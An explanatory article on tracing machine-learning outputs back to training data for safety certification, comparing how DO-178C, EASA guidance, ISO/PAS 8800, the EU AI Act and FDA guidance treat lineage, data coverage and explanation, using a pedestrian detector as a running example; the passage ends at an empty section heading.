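# Tracing machine-learning outputs back to training data for safety assessment

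## What a trace is, and why a trained model breaks it

In software engineering, traceability is the practice of recording which requirements each part of a system exists to meet. Safety standards such as DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles require it for software whose failure could kill someone. With good traces, an assessor can find the reason for any piece of code and the code that fulfils any requirement.

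Machine learning breaks this chain. An ML component (the part of a system that has learned from data) gets its behaviour from a training run rather than written instructions, so engineers can't trace that behaviour to a line of code. In artifact tracing, they try to restore the chain by linking requirements to features of the training data, the data to the training run, the run to the model, and the model to its outputs. It is an open question how many of those links they can make and how far an assessor could rely on them.

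### One function and its traces

An artifact is any item that developers deliver or keep from development, such as a requirement, a source file, a dataset or a test report. A trace is an explicit link between two artifacts, recording that one justifies, produces or tests the other. In ordinary code, a trace can be as simple as a comment. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a requirement with the ID `REQ_123` and a function that implements it. An engineer links the two by typing the ID by hand in a comment above the function.

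Suppose the function belongs to a car that must warn its driver about speeding. The high-level requirement, which states what the software must do, is "warn the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit". A programmer can't implement that without knowing by how much and for how long, so the engineers refine it into a low-level requirement, `REQ_123`: "set the warning flag when the measured speed has stayed more than 3 km/h above the limit for two seconds". This meets DO-178C's definition of a low-level requirement as one "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". The programmer writes the function and tags it with that ID. A tester writes a test that simulates three seconds at 5 km/h over the limit, checks the flag, and tags the test with the same ID.

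Bidirectional traceability means that people can follow such traces both ways, so that every requirement has an implementation and vice versa. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, describes its uses. A reviewer working up from the code may find a function with no parent requirement, which NASA calls an "orphan". The project team then has to decide whether the function is necessary and, if it is, write the missing requirement. A reviewer working down from the requirements may find one that no code is linked to, most likely because somebody forgot it. When a requirement changes, say from 3 km/h to 5, the traces show which function and test need to be checked again.

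A trace is much weaker than a proof. The tag on the function is only a claim that the function serves the requirement, with no reasons given. Aravantinos and Diehl describe traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, useful mostly because writing them forces people to think about a justification at all. Tags are easy to write, but covering everything in both directions is hard.

There is some evidence that keeping traces is worth the effort for code that people write. In the workshop proceedings *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Patrick Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people redid real programming tasks from two existing projects, half of the tasks with traces and half without. With traces, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. A follow-up on 24 open-source projects found a significant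 relation between traceability and a component's defect rate. The experiment is stronger evidence, because the follow-up shows only a correlation, and careful teams may both keep better traces and make fewer mistakes.

### The same chain for a pedestrian detector

Nobody knows how to program a pedestrian detector by hand, so a car might use a neural network that receives a video frame from a camera and draws a box around each person in it. One of the detector's high-level requirements is "detect pedestrians at night up to 50 metres". Some of the training images show night scenes. "Night" is a data feature, which is a property that some training examples share, and the images that have it form the night slice of the dataset. On a test drive, the detector draws no box around a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead on a dark road. The assessor wants to know why the detector missed the pedestrian,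 and the engineers want to know what to change.

This is a supervised-learning project, meaning that people supply the right answers for the training examples. Aravantinos and Diehl go through the artifacts that such a project leaves behind. For the detector they would be, in order:

1. Raw data: the camera frames, with the code that cleans and reshapes them.
2. Labels: the boxes that annotators drew around the pedestrians.
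3. Splits: a training set from which the network learns, a validation set on which the engineers compare versions, and a test set that they use only once, at the end.
4. Architecture: the layers of the network and how they connect.
5. Learning configuration: everything else that shapes the training run, including the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong a prediction is), hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the random seeds and the software versions.
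6. Weights: the numbers that training produces, often many millions of them.
7. Test results: for instance the share of pedestrians that the network finds.

The order is a little idealised. Engineers train, check the validation score, change the architecture or configuration, and train again, sometimes for months.

Like the chain for the speed warning, this one starts with a high-level requirement and ends with executable code, but it has a gap in the middle. `REQ_123` contained everything the programmer needed, whereas nobody can write a requirement that would let a programmer fill in the pedestrian detector's weights. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this gap is no accident, because if engineers could break "detect pedestrians" into subproblems precise enough to code, they would code them instead of using a network. People turn to networks in computer vision because decades of trying to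 decompose such problems by hand gave worse results.

The argument is conceptual, and it attributes the gap to the task, not to neural networks as such. A network trained to imitate a known formula would presumably still have that formula as its low-level requirement. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and the paper includes the reviews in an appendix. None of the three reviewers disputed that the links are missing, but one complained that the proposed replacements were only roughly sketched. Another praised the idea of tracing every version of the network, but saw nothing in the links from requirements to data to give confidence that the trained network would meet its requirements.

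It is tempting to reply that the weights do have a source, namely the training set, the architecture and the learning configuration, and Aravantinos and Diehl do propose to put these three where the low-level requirements used to be. But a folder of images requires nothing. Each of the uses of a trace runs into trouble:

- If the network has never learned to handle night scenes, no reviewer can search the weights for the missing part. A poor score on night images is the only symptom, and it appears only if the test set contains night images.
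- The network may have learned something that nobody asked for, such as finding people by the glow of the street lamps they tend to stand under. That would be a shortcut, a correlation in the training data that a model relies on although it has no causal bearing on the task. No orphan function exists for a reviewer to stumble on.
- If the requirement changes from 50 metres to 60, the engineers collect more images and retrain, and any of the weights may move, including those that mattered for daylight.

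Testing also provides less assurance than it does for ordinary code. A project can require the speed warning to pass every test, but nobody expects a pedestrian detector to find every pedestrian in the test set, so a single miss does not by itself prove a fault. Low-level tests are no longer possible, because there are no low-level requirements to check.

In the 2017 proceedings of Antoniol and colleagues, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where a trace from a requirement should end. Their example, close to this one, was a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians. The trace could end at particular parts of the network or at training examples, such as a set of a million images of people crossing. They left the question open. Aravantinos and Diehl saw little value in tracing directly between weights and data. They wrote in 2018 that software could in theory record which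 examples most influenced a given weight, but that a reviewer would learn nothing from the list because nobody could interpret the role of one particular neuron.

### Lineage and attribution

What counts as repairing the chain depends on what people mean by tracing, and the terminology is inconsistent. *Traceability Fundamentals*, by Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, provides a reference vocabulary, with a glossary that members of the research community endorsed. Yet Holtmann, Steghöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Cutting through the Jungle*, found that definitions partly contradict each other even within requirements engineering, the field that coined the term, and that researchers who work with software models use the same words for different things. The term "artifact" is also used loosely, and in *Tracing Safety- and Security-Critical Artifacts and Where to Find Them*, Specht, Herrmann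 and colleagues (2026) compiled 437 types of artifact from 259 publications on safety and security tracing.

*Artefacts in Software Engineering* (2018) defines an artefact as "a self-contained work result, having a context-specific purpose", with a physical representation, a syntactic structure and a semantic content. A file of weights has the purpose, physical form and structure, but nobody can read its semantic content. Rogers and Crisan (2023), in *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, call an artifact traceable if there is a clear definition of what it is and of how and when it came about, and a lineage of how it has changed. The weights could meet all these conditions without anyone knowing why the model missed the pedestrian.

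"Artifact tracing" has no settled definition. From here on, it means linking requirements, training-data features, the training run, the model and its outputs through explicit traces. This definition covers two different kinds of link, lineage and data attribution.

Lineage is the record of which data, code and settings produced which model. Many authors use "provenance" to mean much the same thing. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) uses a strict version, in which people can list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any artifact. The paper also describes what goes wrong without it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, contained over a thousand confirmed items of child sexual abuse material. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on the collection.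 The observatory recommended withdrawing those models where feasible. Nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

Even a careful lineage record is harder to verify for a model than for ordinary software. When the same source files always compile to the same program, an outsider can repeat the build and compare the results. Aravantinos and Diehl want the learning configuration to be complete enough that, with the data and the architecture, it fixes the weights uniquely. But according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, because tiny numerical differences compound over millions of training steps. If an outsider retrains the model and gets different weights, the mismatch doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the original, so somebody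 still has to vouch for the record.

Data attribution is an estimate of how a model's output would change if developers removed or reweighted given training examples. It is a claim about a model that usually does not exist. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) defines the contribution of a source by comparison with a model trained without it, and keeps this apart from "corroborative" attribution, which asks only whether a document supports an output. A document can do that even if the model never saw it in training. *GUDA* (2026) applies the comparison to whole groups of examples, which suits a feature like "night". The quantity that such methods try to estimate can be written as

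$$\tau_B(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[B(\theta_{D,\xi})-B(\theta_{D\setminus S,\xi})\big]$$

Here $D$ is the full training set, $S$ the examples to leave out, $\xi$ the random seed and $\theta$ the model that training produces. $B$ measures the behaviour of interest, such as the share of night-time pedestrians that the detector finds. A positive value means that leaving out $S$ makes the model worse. The formula averages over seeds because training runs differ by chance. The engineers would have to retrain the network, preferably several times, to get the exact value for a single $S$, so attribution methods estimate it instead.

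For the missed pedestrian, lineage might show which version of the dataset this version of the detector was trained on, and how many night images from a particular camera that dataset contained. Attribution would address whether the detector would have drawn the box without some of those images. Even a complete lineage record does not contain this information.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested how much the two can differ. They generated 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks, so they knew exactly how each was made and whether it contained a planted shortcut. They trained a small model for tabular data on these tasks and evaluated it on 22 real datasets. They ranked the tasks with influence functions, an attribution method that uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of a removal, and checked the ranking by removing tasks and retraining. Removing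 the top 5% of tasks lowered the model's ROC-AUC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) by 0.013, compared with 0.002 ± 0.004 for random removals of the same size.

Among the shortcut tasks alone, removing the highest-ranked ones lowered the score by 0.043, while removing an equal number at random lowered it by 0.016. All of these tasks carried the shortcut label in the record, so the label could not have distinguished the important ones. The attribution scores were also only a modest guide to a task's origin, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.62. This is a preprint from a company laboratory, the model is small, and the overall effect is about one hundredth of a point, so the results are little evidence about camera networks, but they do make it hard to treat a record of origins as a measure of influence.

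Existing tools tend to supply one link or the other. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, note that programs such as MLflow record versions and settings but give little insight into how single samples shaped the training, while influence scores are not tied to a verifiable record of training events. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, reports the same gap in attribution tools, since none of those surveyed connects to data lineage. Both papers present a tool to fill the gap, so their accounts of its size call for a little caution.

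The system by Chen and colleagues logs the use of each sample during training, computes contribution scores at saved checkpoints, and records a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs in a blockchain. An auditor can then detect whether anyone has altered a score, but not whether the score was originally right. Nautival stores a compressed gradient for every training example, together with its source file, during training. This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a language model with a billion parameters. But in Nautival's tests with backdoors and wrong labels planted in the training data, the attribution scores were no better at finding them than measures that need less computation, such as the size of the gradient. Wrongly labelled night images are among the first things the pedestrian detector's engineers would want to find.

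## What safety standards and regulators ask to be traced

How far the pedestrian detector's engineers have to go depends partly on what an assessor can demand of them. Rules for machine learning could require any of four things:

- **Lineage:** the engineers record how they produced this version of the detector.
- **Coverage:** they show that their images span the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which they claim that the detector works, such as night, rain and distances up to 50 metres.
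- **Explanation:** they give the driver or the assessor some way of understanding why the detector drew a box or failed to draw one.
- **A demonstrated link from data features to outputs:** they show, for example, that the detector finds people at night because it learned from the night images, and that it doesn't go by the glow of street lamps.

Regulators often ask for lineage, coverage and explanation. Going by public accounts of their texts, none plainly asks for a demonstrated link between a model's outputs and its training data, though a few come close.

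### Conventional software

DO-178C grades airborne software by what a failure could do, from level A, where it could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. RTCA publishes and sells the standard, so outsiders depend on secondary accounts. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a single-author preprint, Zietsman (2026) says level A requires two-way traces across system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. Traces must also connect the requirements with their tests. Orphan code, meaning code that traces to no requirement, is a finding against the applicant even if it works correctly.

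The number of objectives falls from 71 at level A to 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. At level D, an applicant must still link high-level requirements to system requirements and to tests, but can leave out the links to low-level requirements and source code. Levels B and C still require those links. Levels A and C differ mostly in how thoroughly people check the work and who checks it. Someone other than the author has to verify 30 of the objectives at level A, but only 5 at level C.

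The gap described in the previous section therefore doesn't arise for a neural network at level D, because nobody requires the links it lacks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advocates starting with functions of this kind, but its stated reason is that regulators and industry can gain experience with them at low risk.

At levels A to C, DO-178C also gives assessors a way to find orphan code. The applicant writes tests from the requirements, runs them and measures which parts of the code they exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is uninformative for a neural network, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test case can reach 100% coverage. If the pedestrian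 detector relied on street lamps, every test would exercise the weights responsible, so the measure would not reveal the shortcut.

ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 are also behind paywalls, but the usual summaries agree on the main points. ISO 26262 requires each safety requirement to refer to its source requirement, to the lower-level requirement or design element that implements it, and to the test or review that verifies it. This applies at all four of the standard's integrity levels, although the rigour of the methods varies.

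IEC 62304, for medical device software, requires developers to link system requirements, software requirements, tests and the measures that control risks. For software whose failure could injure someone, it also requires them to trace a hazardous situation to the software item involved, the specific software cause, the measure that controls the risk and the check that the measure works. If the same chain were applied to a neural network that missed a pedestrian on a dark road, engineers could easily name the network as the software item but would struggle to name the specific cause.

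### EASA's guidance for learned components

Aviation bodies were early to document the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), written by SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE, reviews whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. The full text is behind a paywall, but Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, list its main concerns. These include that a model defined by data doesn't fit the usual ways of capturing and tracing requirements, and that gaps in the training data can lead to behaviour that is hard to detect with conventional verification.

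The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explored a replacement with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software with machine learning. They published a first report in 2020, using a visual landing aid as its example. In a second, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, used a system that spots other aircraft. Both are built around a "W-shaped" process, which takes the V-shaped sequence of specifying, building and verifying that engineers already follow and adds steps for data and training:

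1. The team creates datasets according to the requirements.
2. It chooses metrics, candidate architectures and a training environment.
3. It trains models and picks the best.
4. It evaluates that model on the test set.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and checks that the performance has survived.
6. An independent check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data correspond to the requirements.

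The independent check verifies the data against the requirements, but not what the network learned from the data. The report is exploratory and carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about certification. Daedalean had a commercial interest in finding a route that applicants could follow.

In Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* (March 2024), EASA turned the process into numbered objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them. An applicant is expected to make these links, among others:

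- from the ODD of the learned component to the operating conditions of the larger system, parameter by parameter
- from the data requirements to the ODD
- from each dataset back to its source data, including the intermediate versions, through operations that the applicant can show to be reproducible
- from the loss function to the performance metrics
- from any requirement without a parent to the safety assessment of the whole system.

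Suppose the pedestrian detector had to meet these objectives. "Night" is an operating condition of the car, and the engineers would have to break it down into conditions that affect the network, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. They could choose a narrower range for the detector than for the car, for example by excluding heavy rain. In exceptional cases, EASA allows a wider range if the extra data improve the model.

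The lineage requirement is weak at the start of the pipeline. If the data come from outside, EASA lets applicants treat a later stage as the origin, provided they explain how the source was managed up to that stage. If the engineers bought a collection of street scenes, their detailed trace could begin at the purchase. A dataset can already contain harmful material by that point, as the abuse images in LAION-5B show.

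To check coverage, EASA suggests that the applicant divide each ODD parameter into ranges, which splits the space of possible inputs into cells, and count the examples in each cell. This is easy on a small scale. With three light levels, five distance bands, three kinds of weather and two degrees of occlusion, the pedestrian detector would have 90 cells, and an empty cell for "night, fog, 40 to 50 metres, partly hidden" would be a clear warning. But ten more parameters with three ranges each would create over five million cells, most of them probably empty.

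EASA also notes that, for images, "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds", and that a check on a few parameters might be too shallow. Drawing on MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning for aviation, it says that assessing completeness will in most cases need extensive expert judgement. The assessment therefore depends on someone deciding which features to count.

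EASA included the last link in the list because data management and training produce requirements that people cannot always trace to higher-level ones. It calls these "derived requirements", a term that DO-178C also uses. They can come from the ODD parameters, data requirements, model architecture and learning configuration. The applicant has to validate them and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. For example, an applicant who chooses a learning rate of 0.001 has to show that they considered its effect on safety, but does not have to identify a safety requirement that justifies it.

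Where an assessor of ordinary code would look for low-level traces, EASA asks for a statistical guarantee, in the form of "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap $G$ is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. One classic bound, which EASA gives as an example, is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, ten million training images and a $\delta$ of 1%, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.55. Under this bound, a detector that missed 2% of pedestrians in training could miss up to 57% on the road. With a billion images, the gap could still be 0.09.

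EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests bounds from the testing phase as an alternative. Even a tight bound would only limit the average error on inputs that resemble the data. It would not show what in an image the network responds to.

The *Concept Paper* also calls for explanation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA distinguishes between explanations for engineers and auditors, who need to justify the model's behaviour, and explanations for pilots and controllers, who need to interpret its outputs. One possible technique is a heatmap that marks the influential parts of an image. A heatmap might show that the pedestrian detector was responding to a street lamp in a particular frame, but not which training images led the detector to respond that way.

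The paper is guidance, but it has some force because EASA bases special conditions for individual applicants on it. At first, EASA will accept only components trained offline by supervised learning. It will accept none at the two most critical levels, A and B, so the new kind of evidence won't be used for functions where a failure would be worst.

### The proposed European aviation rules

EASA began turning this guidance into regulatory material with its proposal NPA 2025-07. Comments were open from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. There is no final outcome yet. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

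A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, and AVweb still described it as a future step. Separately from that proposal, EASA (2026) opened a consultation in June on a proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper*, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present.

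EASA (2026) set out the framework behind NPA 2025-07 in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Under the framework, applicants need evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain, with control over which version is in use and a clear link to the safety assessment. They also have to control how they collect, select and label data, and the data have to be representative. People need information about the system's function, limits and outputs, in detail that fits the situation.

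EASA doesn't ask for the fourth link, which would mean showing which property of the data produced which behaviour. The paper does say that "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data and learning process", but in context this is a reason for controlling the data and the training.

### The international aviation standard and the FAA's objection

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary code. The standard is late: SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gave June 2026 as the publication target, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to work through, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and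 worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

The draft isn't public, so the best available guides to it are the slides and the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues. According to the slides, the low-level design "developed by the machine is not directly traceable to functional needs". Under the draft, applicants would define requirements for the learned component and its data, then check that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet them. They would also have to check that the model keeps its performance on the target hardware. In a second-hand account, Zietsman describes the result as a shift from tracing code to tracing the lineage of data and models.

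The first issue would cover only supervised learning systems that do not learn in operation and are no more critical than level C. Human factors are outside its scope, so it is unlikely to cover explanations for pilots in much detail. The committee also treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is practical for an assessor who needs a pass mark, but an overall score can hide poor performance on one slice of the data, such as pedestrians on unlit roads, unless that slice has its own threshold.

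Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, by contrast, is concerned that the standard emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for properties such as the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to give evidence that the deployed system meets them. It also asks for data completeness, meaning that the modelling data must cover the whole domain of valid inputs. Under this approach, coverage matters as much as it does in Europe, but lineage probably matters less.

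The same paper says that certification under the FAA's roadmap will require applicants to show that AI decisions are "traceable to requirements". It derives this demand, which would be strong if the FAA took it literally, from the roadmap's principle against personifying AI. As the FAA words it, that principle is about treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly, and it contains no method for tracing a decision.

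### Standards for cars and for other industries

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fits the pedestrian detector most closely. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles, including errors that arise because a model's outputs are not good enough even though no component has failed. ISO sells the text, but the free contents list shows clauses on deriving AI safety requirements, data, verification and the assurance argument. The data clause sets out a life cycle that begins with a safety analysis of the dataset and continues through requirements, design, verification and validation to maintenance.

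A safety analysis of a dataset comes closer to the fourth demand than anything in the aviation texts. The detector's engineers would ask what could go wrong on the road if the data lacked, for example, people in dark clothes, and then write a data requirement to prevent that. This links a data feature to an output, but only as a prediction about a network that doesn't exist yet. Someone would still have to show that the finished network behaves as predicted, and for the predicted reason.

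ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety and AI in any industry. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can handle the first with existing safety standards and the second by adding other methods to make up the shortfall. No adequate set of methods is known for the third. The report treats transparency and explainability as a property that affects risk. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in preparation in 2025, is a three-part technical specification and can therefore contain requirements.

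UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The safety case must cover certain topics, including the ODD and the data for training and validation, but developers largely choose their own methods. If engineers argued that their detector was safe at night because its training data included night images, a reviewer could ask for evidence of that link, but the question might never come up if they relied on test results alone.

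### The EU AI Act and the FDA

The AI Act is binding law and sets broad data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include listed uses such as recruitment and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 10 requires providers to track where their datasets came from and how they prepared and labelled the data, check for harmful biases and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. This last requirement is close to ODD coverage, although the Act doesn't use the term.

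Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the origin and main characteristics of the training data, the methods for selecting, labelling and cleaning them, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and dated and signed test reports. This documentation records a fair amount of lineage, but it is written for people to read, and Annex IV doesn't require a machine-readable link from each model version to each training example.

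Article 12, the one that mentions traceability, requires the system to record events automatically while it is in use, so that people can trace how it functioned. Such a log in the pedestrian detector might show that the car recorded no pedestrian at 22:14, but it would not connect that miss with anything in the training set. Article 13 also requires the system to be explainable enough that whoever deploys it can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

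The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Articles 10 to 12 don't apply directly to aircraft, because aviation already has its own certification system. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that regulators must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The first result is NPA 2025-07, which EASA presents as a response to the section of the Act that contains those requirements. The Act treats cars similarly, so Articles 10 to 12 would apply to a pedestrian detector only through future rules on vehicles.

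The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe in their applications how they collected, processed and annotated their data, how they kept development and test data separate, and how well the data represent the device's intended patients. It also recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and giving users clear information about the model. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

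Subgroup results can show a manufacturer which slices of the data to examine. If a device that reads scans does worse on older patients, the manufacturer can start with their scans. The result doesn't establish a cause, since those scans might be scarce in the training data, badly labelled or harder to read.

### The demands side by side

In the table, "link" means a demonstrated link from data features to outputs.

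| Text | Status | Lineage | Coverage of the ODD by data | Explanation of outputs | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, ISO 26262, IEC 62304 | Voluntary standards, widely used to show compliance | For code, not training data | No | No | No |
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | Guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NPA 2025-07 (from EASA's summary) | Draft | Partly, through control of data and versions | Yes | Yes | No |
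| ED-324 / ARP6983 (from slides and secondary accounts) | Draft of a voluntary standard | Yes | Yes | Unlikely for users, as human factors are out of scope | No |
| FAA expectations (from Bezzecchi and colleagues) | Policy | Less emphasis | Yes | Human understanding or oversight | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (from the contents list) | Voluntary standard | Through the dataset life cycle | Through data requirements | Not clear from the outline | Predicted in a safety analysis |
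| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report without requirements | No | No | Discussed | No |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | As the safety case needs it | Yes, in the safety case | As the safety case needs it | Only if the argument relies on it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 to 13 and Annex IV | Binding law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes, as documentation | Representative for the intended purpose | Enough to interpret outputs | No |
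| FDA guidance of January 2025 | Issued as a draft, not binding | Recommended | Recommended, for the intended patients | Information for users | No |

One more text, from the UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025), comes close to a yes in the last column. It recommends particular care in explaining how a system can meet the intent of its high-level requirements through a combination of hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements and the learning approach, along with verification. Such an explanation would cover the whole chain, but it is only recommended, and an applicant could provide it without isolating the effect of any single data feature.

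Because of this omission, the pedestrian detector's engineers could record the origin of every image, fill all 90 cells and provide heatmaps on request, and still have a detector that relies on street lamps. It could do well on night tests that contain the same lamps, then miss people on an unlit country road. Coverage offers little protection against a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It would expose this one if someone had made street lighting an ODD parameter, because the cells for unlit roads would be nearly empty.

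The regulators don't say why they leave out the link between outputs and training data. A likely reason is that there is no accepted method of producing the evidence. For now, EASA expects applicants to add other safety measures where they cannot fully understand a model's logic.

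## Conceptual proposals for what the traces should connect

Regulators don't specify where a trace from a safety requirement should end, so several groups of researchers have proposed their own endpoints. In the 2017 proceedings of Antoniol and colleagues, Borg, Englund and Durán had left open whether it should end at the network, at parts of it or at training examples. They also mentioned that a trace could bypass the network and end in a "safety cage", which is ordinary software that limits the harm a wrong output can do. The car with the pedestrian detector might have a radar check that brakes for any large object ahead, regardless of the camera network's output. An assessor could read that code, but it would justify the car's behaviour without explaining the detector's.

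Borg returned to the question in Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report. He listed five candidates: the code that calls the machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights and the training examples. He thought engineers might need several of them, because safety evidence is usually meant to be exhaustive, but he didn't say what an assessor would learn from each.

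### From the requirement to the dataset

Aravantinos and Diehl gave a more detailed answer in 2018. They replaced low-level requirements with the training set, the architecture and the learning configuration, because training software needs these to produce a network, just as a programmer needs low-level requirements to write code. They also divided the source code into the architecture that runs in the car, which people write, and the weights, which training generates. Some of the resulting traces are easy to record, such as which dataset version produced which weights, but Aravantinos and Diehl note that teams often lose track of even that.

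*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats the trained model itself as the low-level requirements. A network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, so a programmer can write code from it without further information, which is what DO-178C requires of a low-level requirement. Under this proposal, training happens before software development starts.

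This satisfies the definition, but leaves a gap between the weights and the high-level requirements, because nobody can trace one to the other. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that such a model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives, and they limit their claim to level D, where those objectives don't apply. They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, but rejected this because DO-178C would then require the applicant to verify all the behaviour that results from the file.

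Aravantinos and Diehl place the gap between the data and the weights, so an assessor can at least inspect the data and the requirements above it. Linking the data to the requirements is harder. Their example is a function that "shall recognize obstacles in urban context". If every training image shows a city, every image traces to that requirement, so the traces don't justify including any particular image.

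One proposal adds a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to the part it shows, and each part traces to the requirement. Writing the model can reveal disagreements, such as whether a stretch of highway inside the city limits counts as urban. Labels can be divided in the same way. If a network reports a pedestrian's position in the frame, its training labels should cover the possible positions.

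Engineers decide how fine the division should be by counting the images that trace to each part. If too many images trace to one part, it is too broad for the trace to explain why any of them is in the dataset. If too few do, the part is too narrow, and the engineers will never manage to fill all the parts. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few". They also expect that engineers will often have to look at the data before choosing a division, which reverses the usual order of writing requirements before implementing them.

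Of the pedestrian detector's 90 cells, 30 are for night. If 30,000 training images trace to "night", those cells hold an average of 1,000 each. If one cell held three images, the engineers would know to collect more or to merge it with a neighbour. But they can't tell from the counts which properties to divide by.

Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), engineers from transport and aerospace companies, developed a similar artifact for a camera system that reads railway signals. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* proposes three documents: general rules for building datasets, a requirement specification for the specific dataset, and a plan for verifying it. A railway expert, a camera expert and a machine-learning expert write them together. The railway expert is responsible for making the data representative, and the camera expert for anticipating how dirt, compression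 or other disturbances affect the images.

Picard and colleagues compare a machine-learning dataset with the navigation databases that aircraft already use. Completeness is easy to define for a navigation database, which might have to include, for instance, every runway and taxiway at every airport in France. Nobody can list every possible view of a railway signal, so the team has to use a sampling rule instead. They also admit that it is notoriously difficult to establish how a dataset's properties affect whether the system meets its requirements. Their documents let an assessor check the dataset against its specification, but the network still has to be checked separately.

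One of the SAFECOMP reviewers who considered the paper by Aravantinos and Diehl raised the same problem. The conference rejected the paper in 2019, and this reviewer objected that tracing data to requirements does not "give any confidence that a trained DNN will fulfill" them. (DNN stands for deep neural network.)

The tag `REQ_123` doesn't prove that the speed warning works, but it leads a reviewer to a few lines of code, which they can read and compare with the requirement. A trace from "night, rain, 20 metres" leads to a thousand images, and the reviewer can judge every one of them suitable and still not know what the network learned from them.

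So the objection holds if anyone offers these traces as evidence about the network, but they have more modest uses. An empty part of the domain model shows a gap before training, and engineers can divide the test set into the same parts and report a miss rate for each. The confidence then comes from the tests, and the domain model helps people decide what to test.

### From each version to its predecessor

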